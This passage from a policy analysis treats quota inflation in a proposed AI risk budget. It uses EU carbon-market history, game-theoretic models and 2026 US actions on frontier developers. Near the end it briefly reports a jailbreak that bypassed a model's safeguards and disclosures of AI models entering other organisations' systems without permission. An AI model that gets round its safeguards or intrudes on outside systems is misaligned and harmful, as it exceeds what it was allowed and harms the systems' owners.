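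The case also shows that faulty national data can distort a central calculation. The Commission calculated the factor from figures that governments supplied, and governments had interpreted the request for data differently. When it recalculated the factor, the Commission also corrected other national mistakes (European Commission, 2017). None of these errors need have come from favouritism, but companies still received too many free allowances for several years.

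### The surplus after 2008

A surplus much larger than the first phase's built up just as the stricter caps took effect. By 2013 companies and traders held about 2 billion unused allowances, more than a year of the system's emissions. The price of an allowance fell from nearly €30 in mid-2008 to less than €5 in early 2013.

The recession was one main cause. Factories produced less and needed less electricity, and emissions in the trading system fell by more than 11 percent in 2009, but the number of allowances did not fall. The Commission had forbidden governments to adjust a plant's allocation after the period began, except in cases such as closure. That rule stopped governments from giving a favoured company extra allowances, but it also let companies keep allowances for goods they no longer made.

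Companies could also use credits from climate projects abroad in place of allowances, up to a limit set in each country's plan, normally at least 10 percent of the national cap. Multiplying each limit by the country's allowed cap gives a total of about 278 million credits a year, more than the 244 million allowances that the Commission had cut from the plans. Allowances and credits together could therefore cover about 2,359 million tonnes of emissions a year. In 2005 the same installations, including those newly added, had emitted about 2,177 million tonnes.

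If companies had used every permitted credit and emissions had stayed at the 2005 level, a surplus of about 0.9 billion would have built up over five years even without a recession. Companies used just over 1 billion of the 1.4 billion credits permitted in 2008–12. Some would have used credits anyway to save money, but the limits were generous enough to undo much of the scarcity that the formula had created.

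The surplus also lasted because, from 2008, companies could carry unused allowances into the next period, unlike in the first phase. This is sensible when a company has saved allowances by cutting emissions early. But after a recession, it left 2 billion allowances from the national plans available in addition to those issued under the single cap of 2013. The EU responded by postponing the auction of 900 million allowances, and in 2019 it began moving surplus allowances into a reserve.

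The Commission had already removed most of the excess from governments' plans, so little of this surplus came from governments favouring their industries. Most of it existed before 2013, so centralisation did not cause it. The new cap did nothing to remove it, because governments and the Commission had based that cap on permitted totals instead of actual emissions. They took years to agree on a correction.

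### Lobbying over the EU's rules

After 2013 a company could no longer ask its government for a larger national total, but it could still try to influence the common rules. The most valuable rule to influence was the list of industries at risk from foreign competition, because listed industries received their full benchmark allocation. An industry could qualify if its carbon costs were high relative to its value added and it traded heavily with countries outside the EU. It could also qualify on trade alone, even if its carbon costs were small.

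Industries responsible for most industrial emissions ended up on the list. The Commission estimated their costs by assuming a carbon price of €30, and it kept that figure when it revised the list in 2014, although the market price was then around €6. Industry groups had pressed for continued protection, and the assumption clearly helped them. It's hard to tell how much of the result came from lobbying and how much from a real fear that factories would move abroad.

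Governments also took disputes about their own industries to the EU level. Poland challenged the common benchmarks as unfair to coal-burning plants. The General Court rejected its case in March 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Poland unsuccessful on allocation of free emissions quotas in 2013* (2013). A few years earlier, Poland could have written an allocation rule for these plants into its own plan, subject to the Commission's review.

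The fixed cap limited the damage from successful lobbying. When more industries qualified for full protection, total claims rose and the correction factor reduced everyone's share. Lobbying also gained a company little over its direct competitors, because a rule for steel applied to every steelmaker in the EU. That protection would be weaker for AI, because so few companies train the most capable models that a rule for one kind of developer could easily apply to just one company.

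## When does a government gain by inflating its firms' quotas?

A government gains by inflating its firms' quotas when its own country gets the benefits and other countries bear part of the risk. How much it can inflate them depends on whether anything limits the total, as the EU's single cap did from 2013. A small model with illustrative numbers for States A, B and C shows how strong the incentive is and what removes it. In the model, as in most economic research on emission allowances, each government is a single decision-maker that looks after its own country.

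### Benefits at home, harm abroad

It helps to count quotas in units of 0.05 percentage points of hazard a year, so that the world budget of 0.60 is 12 units. If a state gives its firms q units and all states together give out Q, the state's net benefit is

a·q − q²/2 − d·Q

Here a is the value to the state of the first bit of quota, for example in tax revenue, economic growth or military power. The term q²/2 makes each further unit worth less than the one before. The last term is the expected harm to the state from a catastrophe. It depends on the world total because a catastrophe that starts in B can also hurt A. Treating this harm as a constant d per unit is accurate enough while the total hazard is small.

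Suppose a is 12 for State A, 10 for State B and 8 for State C, and d is 2 for each. Another unit of quota is worth a − q to a state with quota q and adds d to its own expected harm. A government acting alone therefore raises its quota until the two are equal, at q = a − d. If the three governments chose together, they would set each quota at a − 6 instead of a − 2, because each unit adds 2 to every state's expected harm, or 6 in total.

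| | Value of a | Quota if states choose together | Quota if each chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 12 | 6 units (0.30 points) | 10 units (0.50 points) |
| State B | 10 | 4 units (0.20 points) | 8 units (0.40 points) |
| State C | 8 | 2 units (0.10 points) | 6 units (0.30 points) |
| World | | 12 units (0.60 points) | 24 units (1.20 points) |
| Probability of catastrophe over ten years | | 5.8% | 11.3% |

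The world's hazard is twice as high when states choose their quotas separately as when they choose jointly. If an impartial rule would give each state its quota under the joint choice, every state inflates its quota by 4 units, a number equal to the harm each unit causes the other two states. This amount doesn't depend on how much a state values AI, so the state with the smallest quota inflates most in proportion. State C triples its quota, while State A increases its quota by two-thirds.

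All three states end up worse off than if they had chosen together. State A's net benefit falls from 30 to 22, State B's from 8 to 0, and State C's from −10 to −18. Yet none of them can improve matters by holding back alone, as State A's position shows:

| State A's net benefit | B and C keep to 4 and 2 units | B and C take 8 and 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to 6 units | 30 | 14 |
| A takes 10 units | 38 | 22 |

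A gains 8 by inflating, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by inflating although all would prefer that none did.

State C would be better off if no one developed AI, with a net benefit of zero. But once A and B use 18 units between them, C gets −36 if it stays out and −18 if it takes 6 units. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same problem among companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, the companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

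A government may also care more about its companies than about the public. If all three governments gave the benefits of AI twice the weight of the harm, they would choose 11, 9 and 7 units, for a total of 1.35 points. That is only slightly more than 1.20, because governments acting alone already ignore two-thirds of the harm.

### When a treaty fixes the national shares

These numbers describe an open budget, in which each state sets its own total and the world total is their sum. The first EU allocation plans worked much like this. In a closed budget, a treaty fixes the national shares, here at 6, 4 and 2 units. A government can still favour one company, but only by taking quota from another company at home, so the world total stays at 12.

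Fixing the world total moves the incentive to get more quota into the negotiations over shares. If State A has a share of 6 units, another unit would be worth about 6 to it. In an open budget, A would gain only about 4, because the extra unit would also add 2 to A's own expected harm. If the world total is fixed and A takes the unit from B, A gains the full 6 because total risk does not rise. Governments therefore have more to gain per unit from fighting over a closed budget than from inflating an open one. They may also settle the dispute by raising the total, much as climate negotiators did when they raised Russia's forest limit. That would inflate the budget before it takes effect.

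A state can also gain from activity that isn't counted. Each small increase in a secret military project would bring State A about 4 per unit, after subtracting the harm to itself. The expected penalty must therefore be at least 4 per unit to deter the project. If inspectors find one in four hidden projects, the actual penalty must be at least 16 per unit.

States will also pay only so much for inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. Both gain from the pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. States A, B and C each gain 8 from cooperation.

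In Gan's model, the agreement becomes harder to keep over time because computing power continues to grow during the pause. The time the country that is behind would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 months two years later. This leaves less time to respond, so each country needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed national gains and costs, so they are not forecasts. But the trend matters for a risk budget, because a national share that a state is willing to respect this year may need stricter inspection next year.

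### What trade changes in a closed budget

If states or companies can trade quotas under a fixed total, the initial allocation may not affect who finally uses them. In the example, 12 units are available and the market price settles at 6, because at that price companies in states A, B and C want exactly 6, 4 and 2 units. Suppose A negotiates an allocation of 9 units, leaving B with 2 and C with 1. A then sells 2 units to B and 1 to C, so the three states still use 6, 4 and 2 units. A earns 18 from the sales, but its larger allocation does not change where the risk arises or how large it is.

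Economists have long known that the initial allocation of emission permits does not affect efficiency when a single authority allocates them and the market works fully. *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* (D'Amato and Valentini, 2011) restates this result. It holds only if the total number of permits is fixed and no buyer or seller is large enough to influence the price. The number of free permits a company receives also must not depend on what it does later, or companies will expand to get more of them.

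An AI quota market would probably fail the second condition. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, so one of them could buy up quota to keep a rival from training. Governments might also forbid sales to foreign competitors, and companies still lack a common scale for measuring hazard. Without a working market, the initial allocation largely determines who may develop what, so governments have more reason to fight over it.

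### What trade changes when states set their own totals

Trade in an open budget gives governments a new reason to issue quotas, because they can sell them. In *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, Helm (2003) compared how many allowances countries issue with and without trade. Once trade is possible, countries that worry more about pollution usually issue fewer allowances, but countries that worry less may issue more, so total pollution can rise or fall.

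States A, B and C illustrate this if they differ in how much a catastrophe would hurt them. Let d be 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so that the world's harm per unit is still 6. Without trade, they choose 11, 8 and 5 units. With trade, the equations that D'Amato and Valentini derive from Helm's model give a price equal to the average harm, which is 2:

| | Issued without trade | Issued with trade | Used with trade |
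|---|---|---|---|
| State A (d = 1) | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| State B (d = 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| State C (d = 3) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| World | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With trade, the state that worries least issues 2 more units and the state that worries most issues 2 fewer, so the total stays at twice the joint optimum of 12. State C loses from trade because it pays A 6 for 3 units but gains only 2.5 from the one extra unit it uses. It would have good reason to veto the market. Helm shows more generally that countries may fail to agree on trade that would cut pollution, or may unanimously approve trade that increases it.

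The exact tie at 24 comes from giving all three states equally steep benefit curves. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark, 2010) gives an example with two countries whose curves differ. When the countries act separately and don't trade, they emit 4⅔ units. Trade reduces this to 4, still three times the joint optimum of 1⅓.

Even this improvement disappears if governments can also tax or subsidise emissions at home. A country that buys permits and fears climate change wants lower world emissions, but issuing fewer permits raises the price of the ones it imports. A domestic tax reduces its companies' demand and holds that price down, so the country can issue fewer. A country that sells permits has the opposite interest and subsidises its emitters. Godal and Holtsmark prove that when governments use these tools strategically, each country emits exactly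 what it would have emitted without trade. Trade then mainly moves income from buyers to sellers, and a country that expects to buy does better by staying out of the market. Most governments can tax or subsidise AI developers, so a market in national AI quotas would be unlikely to correct inflated totals.

In a common market, a government's extra quotas also benefit other countries' companies. If State A issues one extra tradable unit, the price falls from 2 to about 1.67 and companies in each state use a third of a unit more. D'Amato and Valentini show that governments choosing separately would therefore issue too many units even if pollution never crossed a border. A government that wanted its own AI champion to pull ahead would gain little from issuing extra tradable units and might prefer quotas that nobody can sell abroad.

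### Why some states would refuse a joint total

D'Amato and Valentini also compare separate choices with a total set centrally for the benefit of all countries. The central total lowers emissions and raises the countries' combined welfare, but some countries may lose. In the example, when harm is equal, each state gains 8 from joint choice, so all should agree. When d is 1 for State A, 2 for B and 3 for C, A's net benefit falls from 47.5 under separate choice to 42, while B gains 8 and C gains 22.5.

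State A would therefore reject an impartial budget unless the others paid it at least 5.5. One extra unit of quota would be enough if A could sell it for 6. Getting states to agree on a fixed total can thus require giving a reluctant state extra quota, which is harmless if another state gives up the same amount. However, D'Amato and Valentini find cases in which no redistribution of permits would win every country's consent.

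### Splitting a fixed national total

A state with a fixed share still has to decide how much of it to give to firms that can trade. In *Strategic Partitioning of Emissions Allowances Under the EU Emission Trading Scheme*, Böhringer and Rosendahl (2008) study this choice for EU members, which had to divide their Kyoto totals between companies in the trading system and everyone else. A country too small to affect the allowance price should make the last tonne of cuts equally expensive in both parts of its economy. A large country that buys allowances can do better by giving its companies slightly more than this rule would, which pushes the price down, and requiring larger cuts from its drivers and households. A large seller does the reverse to keep the price up.

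Böhringer and Rosendahl simulated the European market for 2010 and found that these strategies nearly cancel out when all countries use them. The allowance price falls from €3.90 to €3.82 a tonne, and total costs are only 2.9 percent above the lowest possible. But if one country acts strategically while the others keep to their real allocation plans for 2008–12, the price ranges from about €6.40 to €11, depending on the country, instead of €9.51. Some of that effect comes from the country correcting its own inefficient plan.

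The real plans would have cost about €8.2 billion, compared with €314 million if every country had acted strategically. Much of this gap arose because the real plans left the spare Kyoto units of eastern members unused and therefore cut emissions almost three times as much. But most western members had also given their trading companies larger quotas than was efficient, which Böhringer and Rosendahl attribute to domestic politics, including lobbying, rather than a calculated attempt to move the price. The pursuit of national advantage can therefore explain why governments might be generous to their firms, but it only partly explains why EU governments were generous in practice.

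Viguier, Vielle and colleagues (2006), in *A two-level computable equilibrium model to assess the strategic allocation*, study a motive closer to quota inflation: the wish to subsidise energy-intensive industry. At the model's upper level, four countries or groups of countries each choose one of four allocation rules. At the lower level, an economic simulation calculates how each combination of rules affects their welfare. The solution assumes that countries can coordinate through a shared signal, as they might in EU negotiations, and that none gains by departing from it. Each version of the game has a single solution, and Böhringer and Rosendahl report that different groups choose different rules in it. Governments under the same directive can therefore have good reasons to treat their industries differently.

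For AI, the closest equivalent would be a state that divides its share between companies with tradable quotas and a military project that cannot trade. A state that expected to buy quota would give its companies a little more and its military a little less. The European simulation suggests that such shifts would do limited damage while all shares stayed fixed. But the simulation had far more participants than an AI market would, and Böhringer and Rosendahl expect stronger effects when participants are fewer and larger.

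### Racing developers also ignore part of the hazard

Companies face the same incentive as states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers racing through the period that the AI Futures Project assumed for its monthly risk cap. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of all of them. With three equal developers, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, just as State A counts only 2 of the 6 units of harm.

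Gan expresses the incentive as the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. If a common rule covered all three, they would together accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points for the later profits
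- 0.50 points because it ignores two-thirds of the hazard
- 7.5 points because a rival might win the market while it waits

The common rule would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. If only one developer slows to the common pace, the others slow somewhat and the chance falls to 57 percent.

Competition for the market seems to matter far more than the hazard that developers ignore, but the two reinforce each other. Without competition, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If developers still competed but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the chance would be 33 percent. Gan chose the strength of competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so competition's large role partly follows from that assumption. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, competition explains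 less than half of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. The model also holds safety effort fixed and leaves out revenue from customers.

States also compete with each other, which the model of A, B and C has so far ignored. Suppose each unit that one state uses also causes each of the other two a loss of 1 in markets or influence. A government acting alone ignores those losses, so the separate choices remain 10, 8 and 6. But the joint optimum falls to 4, 2 and 0, because part of each state's gain is now taken from the others. Choosing separately then produces four times as much hazard as the joint optimum, instead of twice as much.

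Gan's formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much national governments could achieve by controlling their own companies. With six independent developers, each would demand a reduction of about 14 points for a month's delay. If three governments each controlled their own developers and did not care which of them won, there would be only three competitors, and each would demand about 8.3 points. National control would thus close less than half of the gap between six racing developers and a common rule. Applying the formula this way is a stretch, since Gan derived it for companies of equal size, but it shows why a government can end the race among its own developers and still race against other countries.

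### When a state would hold back by itself

A government has no incentive to inflate its firms' quotas if its own country bears all the harm they cause, as it would in an accident that stayed within its borders. The governments would then each subtract the full 6 from a and choose 6, 4 and 2 units without any treaty. If two-thirds of the harm stayed at home, they would choose 8, 6 and 4 units, or 0.90 points in total. Inflation is therefore a greater concern for an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI than for the failure of a national power grid.

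A state's own losses from a worldwide catastrophe can also be enough to deter it from inflating its quotas, but only if the harm is very large compared with the benefits. With d at 12, none of the three states would want any quota. With d at 8, the joint optimum is already zero, yet A would still take 4 units and B would take 2. A government that underestimates the danger acts as if its d were lower, so it can also inflate its quotas out of honest optimism.

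Between these extremes, a state's best choice may depend on what it expects other states to do. Suppose the first bit of quota is worth 8 to State A if its rivals keep to their shares and 12 if they don't, because A then fears falling behind. With d at 2, A chooses 6 units in the first case and 10 in the second. A therefore has no reason to exceed its own share if the others keep to theirs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the usual case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack to prevent it, and a loss of control would threaten even the winner. A state that cares mainly about its survival should then prefer mutual restraint and race only if it thinks others will. The argument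 is weaker for more ordinary AI development, which a risk budget would also cover, because there a state can gain a lot from a little extra risk.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates where the change occurs. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone gains W if it works as intended and loses D if it causes a catastrophe, while mutual restraint is worth zero. Racing against a rival that holds back then stops being attractive when the probability of catastrophe exceeds

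W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 percent. Above the threshold, either restraint or a race can be stable, depending on whether the sides trust each other. This calculation treats development as a single decision to build or not. But a government that raises its firms' quotas slightly adds much less risk, and it may find each increase worthwhile even if it would never accept the whole risk at once.

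States can also have reason not to inflate quotas when they deal with each other repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma between A, B and C, a state that inflates alone gains 8 in the first year. If the others notice and inflate from the second year on, it loses 8 in every later year compared with continued cooperation. Holding back is then worthwhile if the government values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. If the others need two years to notice, it must value them at least 71 percent as much.

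*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a richer game of this kind. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the hazard from moving ahead of safety is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels the companies may either race or keep pace with safety, and at high levels only restraint is stable. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both favour restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies that maximise profit, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

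## Would governments inflate quotas for their own AI champions?

Governments would probably inflate quotas for their leading AI companies if each could set its own national total. Several have already opposed safety rules to protect such companies. But governments don't always side with their champions. In June 2026 the US restricted two of its leading developers because it saw a threat to national security. No government has divided an AI risk budget, so the closest evidence is how governments treat AI developers under other rules, with the carbon market as an analogy.

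### What makes an AI champion hard to refuse

Few companies can train the most capable models. In the United States, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. EU governments had to write general rules for about 11,400 factories and power stations, but a government with three developers could decide each quota individually, and each company could complain directly to the head of government.

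A larger quota would also be worth far more to an AI developer than extra allowances were to a steelmaker. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a larger quota raised that value by 1 percent, the company's owners would gain $14 billion. By comparison, a year of carbon allowances for the whole EU was worth between €22 billion and €66 billion.

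Governments want powerful AI for military reasons too. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe the US and China as competing for a "superintelligence" that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. A government that believes such an advantage is possible will see a rival's larger quota as a threat and want to raise its own. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the US has no incentive to bind its companies through an international agreement because it can regulate them at home whenever it chooses.

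Some governments also invest in or buy from their own AI developers. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the start-up Mistral, and in 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small compared with private investment, but they give the governments that would set the quotas a direct interest in what the companies can build.

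### How France, Germany and Italy defended their AI companies

The closest precedent comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed obligations for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many uses, but national governments still had to agree. At a technical meeting on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy in particular turned against any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the governments' sudden U-turn to pressure from national AI companies.

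Later that month the three governments set out an alternative in a joint paper. According to Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) reports that the codes would at first carry no sanctions. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it kept to its code.

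The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied hard for this position. Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. He played a key role in turning the French government against the rules, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against business influence in the EU, concludes that the two start-ups made the decisive difference after Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had spent months lobbying for weaker rules.

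The episode resembles quota inflation because governments asked for looser treatment of the kind of model their own companies made. But protecting champions does not fully explain it, since Italy joined the other two governments without having a developer of similar standing. The looser rules would also have helped US companies as much as European ones, and ministers may have sincerely believed that regulation should target uses. Much of the evidence about who persuaded whom comes from campaigners against corporate lobbying.

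The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the Parliament also had to approve the law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Corporate Europe Observatory and two other watchdogs complained that the law largely exempted general-purpose AI, which is more accurate for smaller models than for the largest ones.

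These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break them. Companies meanwhile focused on the code of practice that explains how to comply. According to a campaigners' report covered in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the companies that pressed the Commission to weaken the code were mainly American. This resembles the carbon market after 2013, when companies began to contest the EU's common rules instead of national plans.

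EU policy has become more lenient since then. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a shift from safety to "competitiveness", which they attribute to industry pressure, fear of a US backlash and worry about growth. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. That proposal is weak evidence that governments favour their AI champions, because it mostly concerned companies that use AI and did not cancel the duties on the largest models.

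Britain had one of the tightest totals in Europe in the first phase of the carbon market. But according to Wilkinson and colleagues, its government has concentrated on attracting US investment despite promising to regulate AI. A government that was strict about power stations may therefore still be lenient about AI.

### The US intervention against Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026 there was little reason to expect the US to restrict its own developers. President Donald Trump had promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, and his administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. It had also withdrawn the national caps on chip exports, partly because they burdened US companies. As late as March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the US government preferred to shield the industry from any regulation.

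That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes this as a sharp change from the earlier push to beat China. On 2 June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

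Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use, some of which Anthropic removes from Mythos. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

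The government has not published the letter or its evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but no official account contradicts its statement in detail.

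Officials' disclosures suggest a fear of foreign misuse. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use advanced models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* records that Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls on 30 June. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it.

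In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. An unnamed company source told Reuters that Anthropic had also added a safeguard to block the technique. Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

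### Restraint, security control or favouritism?

The interventions seem aimed more at controlling who may use powerful models than at limiting total risk. The June letter regulated foreigners' access but did not limit how capable a model Anthropic could train. When officials relaxed it, they first let "trusted" US organisations use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable stayed unavailable. A government trying to minimise danger from the models would more naturally have released the safer version first.

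Keeping the models away from attackers still reduced the chance of a serious cyberattack while the controls lasted, and Anthropic's new safeguard may have reduced it for longer. But the letter did little to reduce the risk of developing a model that escapes human control, because development could continue. A risk budget would have to cover both risks.

Some observers suspected a third motive, hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by calling it a "supply-chain risk". According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic in that dispute. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June letter was another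 attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written by national security lawyers, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes it as showing that Anthropic was not the only target. The government still treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a legal order and lost two products that were already on sale, while OpenAI got a request and delayed a launch by twelve days. But a request was enough for a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so timing may explain part of the difference. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of abusing its power, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been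 legitimate.

If a country's share were fixed, a government that favoured one domestic company would have to take the extra quota from that company's domestic rivals. This would be unfair to the rivals but would not raise the country's total risk or the world's. The June events are therefore better evidence that a government might distribute quotas unfairly at home than that it would exceed its national share.

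### A secret framework and the fear of Chinese rivals

In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework but did not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covers. Critics on both left and right doubt that it is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the arrangement in practice an involuntary approval system.

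Three leading companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed a draft of it and submitted edits in July, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. Officials may have needed their technical knowledge, just as EU governments needed companies' emissions data for the carbon market in 2004. The companies that supplied that data gained from figures that were too high. Developers that help to define a dangerous model could similarly gain from a definition that excludes their own models or burdens competitors.

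Smaller developers fear the second outcome. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports their concern that the framework could steer customers towards a few "government-approved" models. The framework also appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones.

In August five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable controls on US models would drive customers to Chinese ones. European industries had earlier made a similar argument for free carbon allowances. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Gioino, thinks customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, although he agrees that unpredictable policy makes matters worse. If he is right, a larger quota would win back few of those customers, but a government could still be persuaded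 to grant one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, so the accord covers current models.) Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out, each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

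1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and aim to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

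The accord sets no limit on risk, computing power or the speed of development. An auditor would check whether controls operate "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. One developer could pass with controls meant to keep its hazard below 0.10 points a year, and another with controls meant to keep it below 2 points. The accord does not require anyone to estimate these hazards or add them together.

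The commitments are also hard to enforce. There are no penalties, and companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Project owners also chose their own auditors under Kyoto's Joint Implementation scheme, and most of the resulting credits were doubtful. AI auditors may be more careful, but the accord doesn't require them to be.

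The accord's timing is evidence of the administration's priorities. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Technology executives had also suggested slowing frontier development. The government therefore had a reason to limit the pace and some industry support for doing so, yet Trump told reporters that companies should police themselves.

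The signatories accept that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. For now, the accord resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, except that those would have been mandatory.

### Reasons to expect restraint

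Governments have good reasons not to let their developers take too much risk, since a catastrophe could kill their own citizens. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article published by a Geneva security policy centre, argues that the major powers already agree on four dangers:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- help with biological or chemical weapons
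- mass manipulation
- AI that its operators can't control

The article also finds countries moving towards similar safeguards. South Korea's rules and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, and several countries want developers to test models before release and report serious incidents quickly. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary announced that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

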